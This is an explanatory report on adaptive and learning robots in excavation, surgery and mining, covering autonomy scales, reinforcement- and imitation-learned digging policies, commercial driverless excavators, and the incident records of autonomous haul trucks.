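# Learning robots in heavy industry and surgery: benefits, risks and safety assurance

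## What is an adaptive machine, and how much of a job can be handed to it?

Adaptive machines are robots and vehicles whose software adjusts their movements to what their sensors detect, or that have learned their movements from data. Older industrial robots repeat a fixed path whatever happens around them. Construction firms, mines and hospitals now use machines called "autonomous", "robotic" or "intelligent", but these machines differ widely in how much of the work people have handed over to them and how much they rely on learning.

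Excavators were digging with nobody in the cab on several American construction sites in August 2026. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, fits ordinary excavators with sensors and a computer. A site manager sets the plan, and the software operates the excavator to carry it out. The company's chief executive told Construction Dive that the machines run only in approved conditions and stop if the system detects a fault (*Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*, 2026).

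According to a January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, the da Vinci is the dominant robot in chest surgery, and a surgeon at a console controls every movement it makes. The excavator is also called a robot, but its software picks the next movement.

### Four kinds of control

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the machine from a distance or at a console. The standard example is the da Vinci surgical robot. Its software may steady the surgeon's movements or scale them down, but it doesn't initiate any movements itself.

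A rule-based machine carries out instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Some dental implant robots work this way. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* describes systems that, while the clinician watches, drill the jawbone and place the implant according to a plan the clinician approved before the operation. Such a machine can still use sensors to measure where the drill is and correct any difference from the plan, but none of this behavior is learned.

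A learned policy is a program, trained on data or by trial and error, that turns sensor readings into machine movements. Nobody writes the rule that connects a camera image to a movement of a loader's bucket. In November 2026, the manufacturer Doosan Bobcat and the Korean company MAUM.AI showed a driverless loader clearing turkey manure. The Construction Index's *Bobcat trials autonomous skid-steer loader* (2026) reports that the loader used a vision-language-action model, a type of network that takes in images and worded instructions and puts out movement commands. Developers normally train such models first and then run them with fixed parameters, in which case the model is called frozen.

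In online learning, a machine's parameters keep changing while it works. Firm examples are hard to find in heavy industry or surgery. In *Guidance Document Clears Up Ambiguity Around Non-Road Equipment Autonomy* (Wartgow, 2025), Nick Libbi of the equipment maker CNH Industrial said that a driverless haul truck "learns more and more" each time it drives the same route. He could equally have meant that the truck updates its own model as it drives, or that engineers collect data from the trips, retrain the model in an office and install a new version, in which case the truck runs a series of frozen models. The two arrangements need different safety checks.

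Machines often mix these kinds of control. A loader may use a learned model to recognise a person and a written rule to stop for one.

### Two properties under one word

"Adaptive" can mean that a machine adjusts its movements to its surroundings or that it keeps learning while in use. A policy can be written as *a* = π<sub>θ</sub>(*o*), where *o* is the sensor readings, *a* is the movement command, and θ is the set of parameters learned in training. In a frozen model, θ is fixed but *a* still changes with *o*, so the same excavator policy will dig differently in gravel and in clay. With online learning, θ also changes, so the same readings can produce a different movement in June than in March.

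An untested combination of readings may make a frozen model produce a bad movement. If it does, it will do so again each time the combination recurs. Test results still apply to the model in use, because it is the one engineers tested. With online learning they apply less reliably, because the model can change after testing. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from those that keep learning after sale, and observed that a continuously learning algorithm may give a different output from the one the agency originally cleared for the same inputs. The medical software the FDA had allowed onto the market by then was typically locked.

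Newer proposals also distinguish autonomy from adaptivity. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists autonomous models and adaptive models as separate items among those that may need extra consideration. *ARC* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing robots in service, grades how a robot learns separately from how independently it acts, and caps the independence of any system whose behaviour may drift between revalidations.

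### How a policy learns

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of skilled people at work. While an operator digs or a surgeon sutures, a computer logs every camera frame and every position of the controls. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters until, given the logged readings, it outputs roughly what the person did. This suits work that experts do better than they can describe. But the recordings mostly show competent people in ordinary situations, so a small error can carry the machine into a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where the policy has no example to copy and is likely to err again. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each step of a hundred-step task, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1 when it recovers at once from every error, but about 5 when every step after the first error is also bad. Developers therefore try to record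 recoveries as well as clean runs.

Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of a demonstrator. The policy tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its parameters to increase the total reward it expects over the whole task. For an excavator, the reward might be the amount of soil in the bucket, minus penalties for time, fuel and collisions. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (Prat, Francos and colleagues, 2026) describes ultrasound robots that use the method to improve the probe's path and the pressure it puts on the skin. Because the method needs a very large number of attempts, many of them disastrous, developers usually run it in simulation, where failures do no physical damage. But simulated soil or tissue only approximates the real thing, and a policy can exploit the inaccuracies. Training also optimizes the reward exactly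 as written, so a danger that the engineers left out carries no weight.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. For example, a policy trained on dry sand may be used on wet clay, or a camera model trained on clean tissue may be used amid smoke and blood. The model may compute a movement from the unfamiliar readings as it would from any others, without halting or raising an alarm, and the movement may be good, poor or dangerous. A stated operating envelope, the set of conditions under which a machine is meant to work without direct human control, only partly helps. *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has separate terms for the conditions a manufacturer designed for, those expected at a site, and those currently around the machine. The training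 data adds another, less clearly defined boundary. A site can fall inside the written envelope ("slopes under ten degrees, no snow") and still differ from everything in the training data.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

Whether a machine learned its movements is a separate question from how much of the job it does. In surgery, the usual scale for the latter comes from a two-page editorial, *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), written mostly by roboticists, with a neurosurgeon and a science-fiction writer among them. It adapts the numbered levels used for self-driving cars into six levels for medical robots, from 0 to 5. Its most useful distinction is between Levels 1 and 2, where the person stops controlling the robot continuously and instead controls it at discrete points. At Level 2, a surgeon might mark where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it.

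Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, made the scheme more precise for surgery by asking who carries out each of four functions: generating the possible actions, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, these functions come from a 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment. Lee and colleagues then graded every surgical robot they could find in FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023.

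| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No autonomy | Nothing; there is no robot | Operates by hand | Outside the review |
| 1 Robot assistance | Steadies, filters or limits the surgeon's motion | Controls every movement continuously | 42 |
| 2 Task autonomy | Runs a preprogrammed action for one task | Supplies the settings and selects the action | 4 |
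| 3 Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient and executes the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan | 3 |
| 4 High autonomy | Picks the best plan, executes it and adjusts it | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5 Full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole procedure | May supervise or step in | 0 |

The three Level 3 machines are more ordinary than the label suggests. One mills bone for hip and knee implants, one guides needles for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared these product lines in 2011 and 2015, before most of the current interest in robots that learn. Accounts of the figure tend to overstate what the machines can do. The review of chest surgery mentioned above, for example, lists suturing as a Level 3 task, but none of the three machines sutures.

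Few of the 49 robots are known to use machine learning. The manufacturers of two had reported machine-learning features to the FDA, which helped align the robot to the patient, steer the camera and take measurements. The makers of three more described such features on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention them. Only one of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 had machine-learning features reported to the FDA, so high autonomy in cleared surgical robots has so far come mainly from programming.

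The count has limits. Lee and colleagues graded each robot by its most autonomous function, so the level is a maximum and may be a poor guide to a typical operation. They counted products, so a robot used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one used in a handful. They also left out robotic radiation therapy. Nobody seems to have published a newer count: *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (August 2026), Prat and colleagues (September 2026) and *The robotic PIANO* (October 2026) all still rely on the review that stopped in December 2023.

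Experts also disagree about which level a given machine belongs to. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots such as the da Vinci at Level 0, because the output is the surgeon's intended motion, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1. Lee and colleagues place bone-milling robots at Level 3, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place them at Level 4 because the machine does the cutting instead of the surgeon's hand. These two ratings differ on whether the level should depend on who cuts or who chooses the plan. Lee and colleagues' rating is a better guide to what judgement has passed to the machine, because a surgeon still approves the plan for the bone. Gumbs and colleagues add that a pacemaker works at Level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. A machine can therefore be almost wholly independent at a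 very narrow job.

### The same numbers on heavy machines

Makers of earth-moving equipment also rate autonomy from 0 to 5, but their levels mean different things from the surgical ones. *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025), from the North American manufacturers' association AEM, puts a driverless haul truck at Level 5, the top, while no cleared surgical robot in Lee and colleagues' review exceeded Level 3. These ratings are not directly comparable, because AEM's Level 5 applies only inside a predefined boundary and under predetermined conditions, and an operator can take control at any time. Yang and colleagues' Level 5 would cover every procedure that a general surgeon performs. The scales also differ lower down. AEM gives "remote excavator operation" as its example of Level 3, although surgical papers put remote control at 0 or 1. AEM defines Level 3 by automated functions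 under active supervision, so the example presumably involves more than direct remote control, but it does not specify what.

ISO's distinction between automation and autonomy matters more than its level numbers. ISO uses "automation" when an operator interacts with the machine and "autonomy" when only a supervisor does, to a limited extent. At Levels 1 to 3, the operator remains ultimately responsible for safe operation, even when an automatic feature is there to reduce a hazard. The supervisor of an autonomous system has only indirect control, so the system itself must perform the fallback, ISO's term for the action that brings the machine to an acceptably safe condition.

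A single number also hides differences within one machine. An excavator both drives and digs, but car-style levels describe only the driving. *Towards a Standard Taxonomy for Levels of Automation in Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery* raised this objection to borrowing them. Berger and Malm (2025), in *Towards industrial autonomy*, propose grading driving, manipulation, fleet coordination and the running of a whole site separately, though they say the criteria for fleets and sites still need work. The British consultancy TRL, in its *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, contrasts a soil compactor, which is fairly easy to automate because its job is narrow, with an excavator, which it expects firms to automate one function at a time. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly asks for separate reports on what the robot does, what the software recommends, how far the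 work proceeds without input, and who can override it, which together tell a buyer or a patient more than "Level 3" does.

### What people trade when they delegate

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a swinging bucket or a blade beside an artery. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Taking the operator out of an excavator lowers the risk by removing one person from the bucket's reach, but the hazard remains because the bucket swings as hard as before. Lee and colleagues point out that surgical robots cannot be ranked by risk using their autonomy levels, because risk depends on the procedure. A Level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles may endanger a patient less than a Level 1 robot working next to the heart.

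A safe state is a condition with an acceptably low risk of harm that the machine can enter after a fault. ISO's near-equivalent is the "minimum risk condition", and its example is a truck that, after a failure, leaves the active haul road before stopping. Stopping on the spot may therefore be the wrong response even for a truck. A safe state is harder to find for a surgical robot, because instruments that freeze halfway through closing a blood vessel leave the patient bleeding, and somebody has to finish closing it.

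This difference affects what each industry can gain. On a building site or in a mine, delegation can remove people from danger entirely. A patient cannot leave the operation, so the main benefit of a surgical robot is precision. It can follow a planned cut without tremor or fatigue, although it will follow a bad plan just as closely. The other potential benefit is higher output, which is clearest in construction. Raczon (2026), in *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites*, reports that one operator supervised three rollers compacting a new runway in Puerto Rico. Bedrock estimates that it takes about five years to master an excavator, and it wants to extend its machines' work into the night.

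In return, people give up control over rare events. Training data and test logs consist mostly of routine work and may not include a burst pipe or a misplaced artery. A person at the controls can improvise when such an event occurs, but a supervisor watching several machines must first notice it and then work out what the machine was doing. Yang and colleagues expected that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills might decline as robots take over more of the handwork, which would leave them less prepared for an emergency than surgeons who trained before the robots came.

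## How do machines learn to dig and lift, and how well do they do it?

Engineers have worked on self-operating excavators since at least the 1990s, and the obvious method is to fix the bucket's path through the soil in advance. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo, 2025) reviews the attempts. A preset path works well in uniform soil but tends to fail when the soil varies. If the ground is harder than expected, a controller that keeps the bucket on its path can stall the machine, while one that lets the bucket deviate brings it up partly empty. Software can calculate a better path from a model of the soil, but somebody has to supply the soil's properties, for example from a site survey or test digs.

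Those properties matter a great deal. An equation that A. R. Reece published in 1964, and that some digging simulators still use, gives the force on a blade of width *w* cutting at depth *d*. In its usual form it is

*F* = *w*(γ*d*²N<sub>γ</sub> + *cd*N<sub>c</sub> + *c*<sub>a</sub>*d*N<sub>a</sub> + *qd*N<sub>q</sub>)

where γ is the soil's weight per unit of volume, *c* is its cohesion (how strongly it holds together), *c*<sub>a</sub> is how strongly it sticks to the metal, and *q* is any load lying on the surface. The N factors depend on friction and on the angle of the blade. Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, used a cohesion of zero for soft soil and 105,000 pascals for hard soil. For a cut ten centimetres deep in their hard soil, *cd* is fifty times γ*d*². So, leaving the N factors aside, cohesion adds fifty times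 as much resistance as the soil's own weight, and in the soft soil it adds none. No camera can read off that number before the bucket goes in.

Hydraulic arms also respond late, because oil has to flow through valves before anything moves. Very small commands fall in a dead zone and produce no movement at all. Grütter and colleagues prepared their software for delays of up to 1.2 seconds and penalised bucket speeds above 0.6 metres per second. At that speed, a bucket travels 72 centimetres in 1.2 seconds, slightly more than the width of the largest rocks in their field trials.

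In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) had an excavator clear steel objects out of the ground. Each scoop may shift the object, change how much soil covers it, and change which part of it the camera sees. A movement that suited the first scoop may push the object out of reach on the second.

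### Training a digger by trial and error

The boulder study shows how reinforcement learning deals with these problems. Operators often have to move large rocks with an ordinary digging bucket because changing to a gripper interrupts the work. Grütter and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, wanted a policy that could do the same.

The team began with a simplified excavator in Isaac Lab, a physics simulator from the chip company NVIDIA that can run thousands of copies of a scene at once. The virtual excavator can turn its cab, move and extend its arm, and tilt its bucket. The team left out the hydraulics and relied on conventional controllers aboard the real excavator to turn speed commands into valve movements. They scanned 50 real rocks and placed the virtual copies on a flat surface. The simulator calculates contact between rock and bucket, but it models soil only as a force on the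 bucket, using a version of Reece's equation, so the soil doesn't pile up in the bucket or grip a half-buried rock.

Six times a second, the policy receives the position, speed and torque of the joints, the position of the bucket, its previous commands, and 20 points on the surface of the rock. On the real machine, those points come from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The policy receives no measurements of the soil. It outputs a speed for each joint.

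The policy earns most of its reward, 20 points, for finishing the task by holding a rock in a curled bucket half a metre above the ground. Much smaller rewards, between 0.005 and 0.075, encourage intermediate steps such as lining up with the rock or getting the bucket underneath it. The policy loses points for jerky commands and for turning the cab while the bucket is in the soil. An attempt fails if, for example, the bucket exceeds 1.2 metres per second, the base of the excavator starts to slide or the rock falls out. No term in the reward concerns people, so any protection for bystanders has to come from another part of the system.

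An untrained policy would almost never lift a rock by chance, so the team started with an easy task and made it harder over five stages. In the first stage, the rock lay directly in front of the bucket in soft soil. Later stages varied the soil and moved the rock further away, and each began only when the policy had succeeded in more than 80% of its last thousand attempts.

The team also used domain randomisation, which means varying the conditions between attempts, including the rock's shape, mass and friction and the delay between command and movement. To succeed in all these conditions, a policy has to react to the joint torques, which indicate how hard the bucket is pushing, rather than repeat one memorised motion. Its record of recent turning commands is long enough to cover the longest delay. Training took the equivalent of about eight years of digging.

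For the field trials, the team moved the policy to a 12-ton Menzi Muck excavator. A person still chose which rock to lift, by clicking on five of its pixels in a camera image. An image-recognition model then tracked the rock while the policy controlled the excavator.

### The boulder results

The team ran ten field trials in each of four conditions, with rocks about 0.4 or 0.7 metres across. A human operator did the same tasks.

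| Rock and soil | Policy in simulation | Policy on the excavator | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rock, soft soil | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large rock, soft soil | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small rock, hard soil | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large rock, hard soil | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| Overall | 94% | 70% | 83% |

The policy changed its technique with the ground. It pushed the bucket straight into soft soil but dragged it along the surface of hard soil, where torque readings were high, on a horizontal path about 40% longer. Nobody had programmed either technique, and the software has no step that estimates soil type. Lifting rocks proved to be a separate skill from digging soil. In simulation, an earlier policy that the same laboratory had trained to fill buckets with soil succeeded with 86% of small rocks in soft ground and with none of the large rocks in hard ground.

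Most of the failures began with the sensors. These sit on the cab, so the arm and bucket can block their view just as the bucket reaches the rock. When small rocks were completely hidden, the tracking failed and the policy no longer had a position for them. The human operator also lost sight of the rocks but remembered where they were. The lidar measured only the exposed part of partly buried rocks. Other failures came from effects the simulator had left out. Soil filled the bucket, leaving no room for the rock, and imprecise turning wedged large rocks against the bucket's side.

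The headline figures make the comparison with people look firmer than it is. Grütter and colleagues write of "human operators", but they tested only one, who had about 300 hours of general excavator experience. That is roughly two months of full-time work, and Bedrock says the trade takes about five years to master. The sample is also small. If the operator made 40 attempts, as the policy did, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 percentage points in the policy's favour to about 31 in the operator's. The drop from simulation to field is better established, at least in hard soil, where the policy's success rate fell from about 90% to little more than 50%. That drop is a good reason to be careful with results that exist only in simulation, such as the 80% success rate that Molaei and colleagues report for a similar rock-lifting policy.

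### Better soil, slower digging

Kadokawa and colleagues addressed the weakness in the soil model. Their simulator represents the ground near the object as separate particles and computes how these push on each other, on the bucket and on the object. The simulated soil can therefore collapse into a hole or slide off a buried beam. But a simulation step with the full set of particles takes about twenty times as long as one with none.

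To solve this, they first trained the policy with the object on a bare surface without particles, then added a thin layer of soil, and finally buried the object under uneven mounds. The policy passed 90% success in simulation within three days. A conventional method that trained only in the hardest setting was at about 20% after a week.

This policy's task is narrower than the boulder policy's. Before each scoop, it takes a depth image and a map of the object's outline and outputs four numbers: two coordinates for where the bucket enters, a depth, and a distance to drag. Hand-written geometric rules turn these into a bucket movement. On a real 12-ton Hitachi excavator, the policy removed I-shaped and L-shaped steel objects from unlevelled ground in more than 90% of trials. A version trained without randomised soil, camera and object conditions succeeded in less than 20%, which is strong evidence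 that randomisation enables the skill to transfer from simulator to machine. The 90% isn't comparable with the boulder study's 70%, because this policy could take several scoops at each object and worked with regular steel shapes.

The excavator took about 230 seconds to remove an object, compared with about 100 for a licensed operator with more than a year of professional experience. The operator made more scoops, but each was much shorter. The software cannot detect when an object falls out of the bucket in mid-movement, so it moves the bucket slowly through 41 intermediate positions to avoid dropping the object. Skipping a position would save about a second but make the digging less stable.

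### One model for the whole cycle

Separate controllers for digging, dumping and moving the arm usually need retuning for every new machine or site. In *ExT*, Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) instead tried the method behind large language models. They pretrained one network on a large, mixed set of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it by training it further on a small amount of new data.

A network with 25 million parameters learned to operate an excavator by imitating demonstrations. Human demonstrations are expensive, so nearly all of these came from other software. A reinforcement-learning policy supplied 150,000 successful digs, equivalent to about 15 days of nonstop digging. Scripted controllers supplied 150,000 demonstrations of dumping and 150,000 of moving the arm. No program could free the simulated bucket when it hit a hidden obstacle, so a person did this by teleoperation, 2,000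 times in about three hours.

Training on several tasks improved the individual skills. On the real excavator, a network trained only to move the arm missed its target by 11.4 centimetres on average, while the network trained on all four tasks missed by 2.2. For dumping, the error fell from 8.5 to 3.6 centimetres.

Zhai and colleagues then ran the whole cycle on the same model of excavator as in the boulder study, using a simple hand-written program to switch between tasks. Each cycle moved 0.96 cubic metres in 36 seconds, or 96 cubic metres an hour. The bucket's capacity is 0.68 cubic metres, so the soil was presumably heaped above the rim. The pace was comparable to that of the laboratory's earlier specialised controllers, but the test included no human operator for comparison and lasted six cycles, or under four minutes.

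The excavator also struck a buried rock, detected the stall from its joint readings, opened the bucket and pulled back. This is useful, but the policy can react only after the bucket hits the object, which hardly matters for a rock but may break a gas pipe.

The fine-tuning results are larger but come entirely from simulation. With 1,000 demonstrations of dumping, a pretrained network reached 96% success, while an identical network without pretraining reached 12%. Zhai and colleagues also changed the digging conditions, using soil outside the training range, a smaller bucket or a stepped limit on digging depth. The pretrained network adapted within 600,000 interactions. The older and smaller digging policy needed 115 million and got worse at its original task. To prevent the pretrained network from losing its skills in this way, the team penalised it for drifting from its pretrained behaviour.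 Without the penalty, it dug about as well in the new conditions but got worse at moving the arm. A contractor who fine-tunes a machine for a new soil would therefore have to retest it on the jobs it could already do.

*From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, September 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, using a separate method for each part of the cycle. Written rules use a lidar map of the pile to choose where to dig. A reinforcement-learning policy moves the bucket there and carries the load away. An imitation-learning policy, trained on 104 scoops by a professional operator, controls the digging using camera images and joint readings. It plans 20 commands at a time and carries out ten before planning again from new images and readings. A fixed routine empties the bucket. The tests used a scaled-down hydraulic excavator that stayed in one place and dug one type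 of soil, and the digging policy was not updated during them.

The learned digging policy brought up an average of 6.52 kilograms per scoop, against 2.68 for a preset movement, over 20 scoops each. The preset movement was basic, so a well-tuned one might close some of the gap. When the target was the highest point of the pile, sensor noise made it jump 300 times in about a thousand readings of an unchanging pile. New rules for choosing the target cut that to one jump, but in six paired digging tests they added only 0.33 kilograms per scoop, and more than half of the total gain came from a single pair.

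In the most informative test, the excavator did three runs of five scoops with nobody intervening. It averaged 6.32 kilograms per scoop, close to the professional's 6.95, but took 39 to 47 seconds per scoop where the professional took 32. It therefore moved about 9 kilograms a minute, roughly 70% of the professional's 13. This slightly understates the machine's rate, since its time includes starting up and finishing. The system's own developer, operating the excavator by remote control, moved about 7 kilograms a minute.

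### Driverless excavators at work

Bedrock's excavators do rougher work on a far larger scale. The company deployed them on three projects in August 2026: a water treatment plant in Nevada with the contractor Sundt, a very large earthmoving job in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and groundworks with Zachry Construction. Oitzman (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* that Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, described the tasks as clearing earth and making rough cuts ahead of more detailed work. Paid work without an operator began in mid-August, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), and one customer plans to test the machines on trenches, which must be dug to a more exact shape.

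The company has published much less than the academics about how its policy learns. Oitzman describes a single machine-learning model, trained over tens of thousands of hours in the field, that handles everything from perceiving the site to moving the arm. Dan Green, a project manager at Sundt, told the trade magazine ENR that several very experienced operators were "teaching how a human does that task", which sounds like imitation learning.

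People work near these machines. Peterson told Oitzman that water trucks drive up and the excavator has to react. Bedrock uses no physical barriers. It says that an excavator stops when a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, and restarts by itself once the area is clear. The system therefore has to detect correctly both when a person is too close and when they have gone. For comparison, the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a start-up's robotic excavator with eight protective measures, including a proximity radar, emergency stops and a digital boundary lined with physical barriers. Barriers still work when detection fails, but they keep other crews and trucks out of the area, which is awkward on a busy site.

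Bedrock's excavator monitors its own progress and calls a remote supervisor if it gets stuck. Bedrock says such interventions are rare and that its first machines are already approaching human productivity. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that the company is the only source for both claims. It also notes that the millions of cubic yards in the launch announcement are the size of the projects, and that Bedrock has not established how much of that its driverless machines have dug.

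In supervised tests before the launch, Bedrock's excavators moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth on a project with Sundt, ENR reported. The volume shows endurance on a real job far beyond anything in the academic experiments, but not how often the supervisors had to step in.

Bedrock advertises a kit that fits onto a contractor's existing excavator in a day, but the machines in its August launch were new ones that it had equipped and tested at its own headquarters. Worn machines, with looser joints and slower valves, may be harder to control. The work so far has also been the kind of digging in which mistakes matter least, since a poor scoop wastes only a few seconds.

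Gravis Robotics in Zurich employs Pascal Egli, who worked on both the boulder study and *ExT*, so the research has a short route to market. The Bobcat loader with the vision-language-action model was still being tested in November 2026. It takes instructions in words, which is more convenient than clicking five pixels, as the boulder policy requires. But a wider range of instructions also gives the model more to misinterpret, and a demonstration by the manufacturer and its software partner is weak evidence of how often that happens.

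### Which benefits anyone has measured

Companies promise more output, relief from a shortage of operators, and fewer people in danger. Researchers have carefully measured only output, and in the published comparisons skilled operators did better than the machines. Zhao and colleagues' small excavator worked at about 70% of a professional's rate, and Kadokawa and colleagues' machine took more than twice as long as a skilled operator.

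Daily output may be a better measure than hourly rate, however. Eric Cylwik, Sundt's director of innovation, described the earthmoving to ENR as much the same task "12 hours a day, seven days a week". A machine working at 70% of a professional's pace would match an eight-hour shift in under twelve hours, and could then keep working. So driverless excavators could pay for themselves even if they never match a good operator's speed, provided they rarely break down or need human help. Nobody outside the companies has published the figures needed to settle whether they do: the volume moved per day, the hours of human support, and the amount of digging that had to be redone.

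The evidence for the labour argument is mixed. In a 2026 survey cited by The Rundown, 42% of American contractors reported delays caused by shortages of workers in any trade, not just excavator operators, and 37% had cut their headcount by at least 5%. Bedrock's figures are harder to accept. The company told Oitzman that 20% of construction workers are over 55 and that more than 40% of the industry will retire within five years. Even if everyone over 55 left in that time, more than a fifth of today's workers, all now 55 or younger, would also have to retire by about age 60.

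Contractors give a more modest and probably more convincing reason. In Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*, Green said that finding operators is less difficult than keeping experienced ones interested through months of repetitive digging in remote places. A machine that does the repetitive digging helps with that even if it needs supervision. Whether it reduces the number of people a project needs depends on how many machines each remote supporter can look after. Bedrock says that interventions are rare, but that is too vague to work out the number.

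Autonomous excavators could plausibly make construction safer, but the effect has not been measured. Oitzman's article reports that construction workers account for 7.5% of the American workforce and 20% of workplace deaths. Those deaths come from every kind of accident, including many that an empty excavator cab would not prevent. An operator who is no longer in the cab can't be hurt when the machine rolls over, but people on foot beside it are no safer unless the software notices them at least as reliably as a good operator would. Showing that requires data on operating hours, incidents and near misses, which The Rundown lists among the evidence still to come.

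Remote control doesn't guarantee that operators stay clear of the machine. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots* describes two construction workers who suffered severe injuries in separate incidents with remote-controlled demolition machines. The machines did not use machine learning. Each worker held a remote control meant to keep the operator outside the danger zone.

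## Have driverless haul trucks made mines safer?

Driverless haul trucks have a long working record, unlike autonomous excavators. Mines in Chile and Australia began using them commercially in 2008, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023), a study for the American workplace safety institute NIOSH. By 2022, mines around the world had about 1,070 of them, two-thirds in Australia. Fleets have grown quickly since then, and by July 2026 the Chinese company CiDi alone had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, according to Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (2026). At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026).

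The safety evidence is geographically limited. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for incident records and found detailed ones only in Australia, while many of the newest trucks operate in China.

### How the trucks find their way

Hauling is easier to automate than digging. Many times a day, a truck carries ore or waste rock over private roads from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, then drives back. Mine staff survey the roads, loading areas and dumps into a digital model and lay out lanes in it. The truck uses satellite positioning to follow its lane.

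Central software gives each truck its next load and destination. Much like railway signalling, it also reserves a stretch of road for one truck and makes other driverless trucks wait until that truck has cleared it. Nearby crewed vehicles, such as graders and water carts, broadcast their positions to the system, and a screen in the cab shows their drivers which stretches the trucks are about to use. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort. Each truck uses lidar and radar to detect anything missing from the system's model. It brakes if an object lies in its path and stops if it loses its network connection.

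Controllers still supervise the fleet from a room at the mine or in a distant city, and an operator in a crewed excavator usually loads the trucks. Staff also have to tell the system about things it cannot sense, for example by lowering the speed limit on a wet road. At one mine, trucks reversed over banks of earth that nobody had surveyed and added to the system's model of the mine. The sensors had detected the banks, but the trucks carried on towards the dumping point after a controller overrode the warning.

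Almost all of this driving is rule-based. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) discusses driverless trucks in terms of artificial intelligence and machine learning, but the trucks it describes follow written rules about lanes, right of way and stopping. Those trucks could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle. A learned model could help with that kind of recognition, and newer fleets may well use one. *Review of key technologies for unmanned driving systems in mining*, a Chinese survey of the field, still lists unreliable sensing and unpredictable mixed traffic among the unsolved problems. The safety record is therefore mainly evidence about written rules on private roads, and only weak evidence about learned policies such as those used for digging.

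### Eleven per cent or ninety?

Todd Pascoe had helped to introduce and run driverless trucks in Western Australia before studying them at Curtin University. Pascoe and two colleagues reviewed one mine's incident database for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was switching from crewed to driverless trucks. They found 566 incidents involving crewed trucks and 432 involving driverless ones.

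Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours driven, about 11% fewer than the 968 for crewed trucks. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% fewer incidents for driverless trucks to about 1% more.

The breakdown by type is more informative. The rates below are the study's counts divided by the hours implied by the totals, about 585,000 for crewed driving and 499,000 for driverless operation.

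| Type of incident | Crewed trucks, per million hours | Driverless trucks, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 968 | 866 |
| Injury | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 231 | 66 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 127 | 0 |
| Sliding or leaving the lane | 34 | 381 |

There were 136 injuries on crewed trucks and three on driverless ones. Drivers mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks, because they sat for long periods, drove on rough roads and were in the cab when excavators dropped heavy rock into the tray behind them. Removing the driver prevents those injuries, however well the software drives. Excluding injuries, driverless trucks had about 17% more incidents per hour than crewed ones.

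Many of those extra incidents were minor, though. The largest group was 190 cases of a truck straying outside its assigned lane. In another 135, the system detected a possible collision with another machine, so these incidents partly reflect the safeguard working. A driver who drifted slightly wide or slowed for a grader would probably not have reported it. The table's categories don't match exactly either, since the study counted slides for crewed trucks and lane departures for driverless ones.

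The leading hazards also changed. For crewed trucks, the most common was a driver who was unaware of the situation, which accounted for a quarter of incidents. For driverless trucks, it was a wet or slippery road (27%), followed by machines cleaning up around the excavator (15%). Loss of communication, which hardly matters to a crewed truck, accounted for 9%. Some driverless trucks slid out of their lanes when they braked hard because of a lost signal or a newly detected object.

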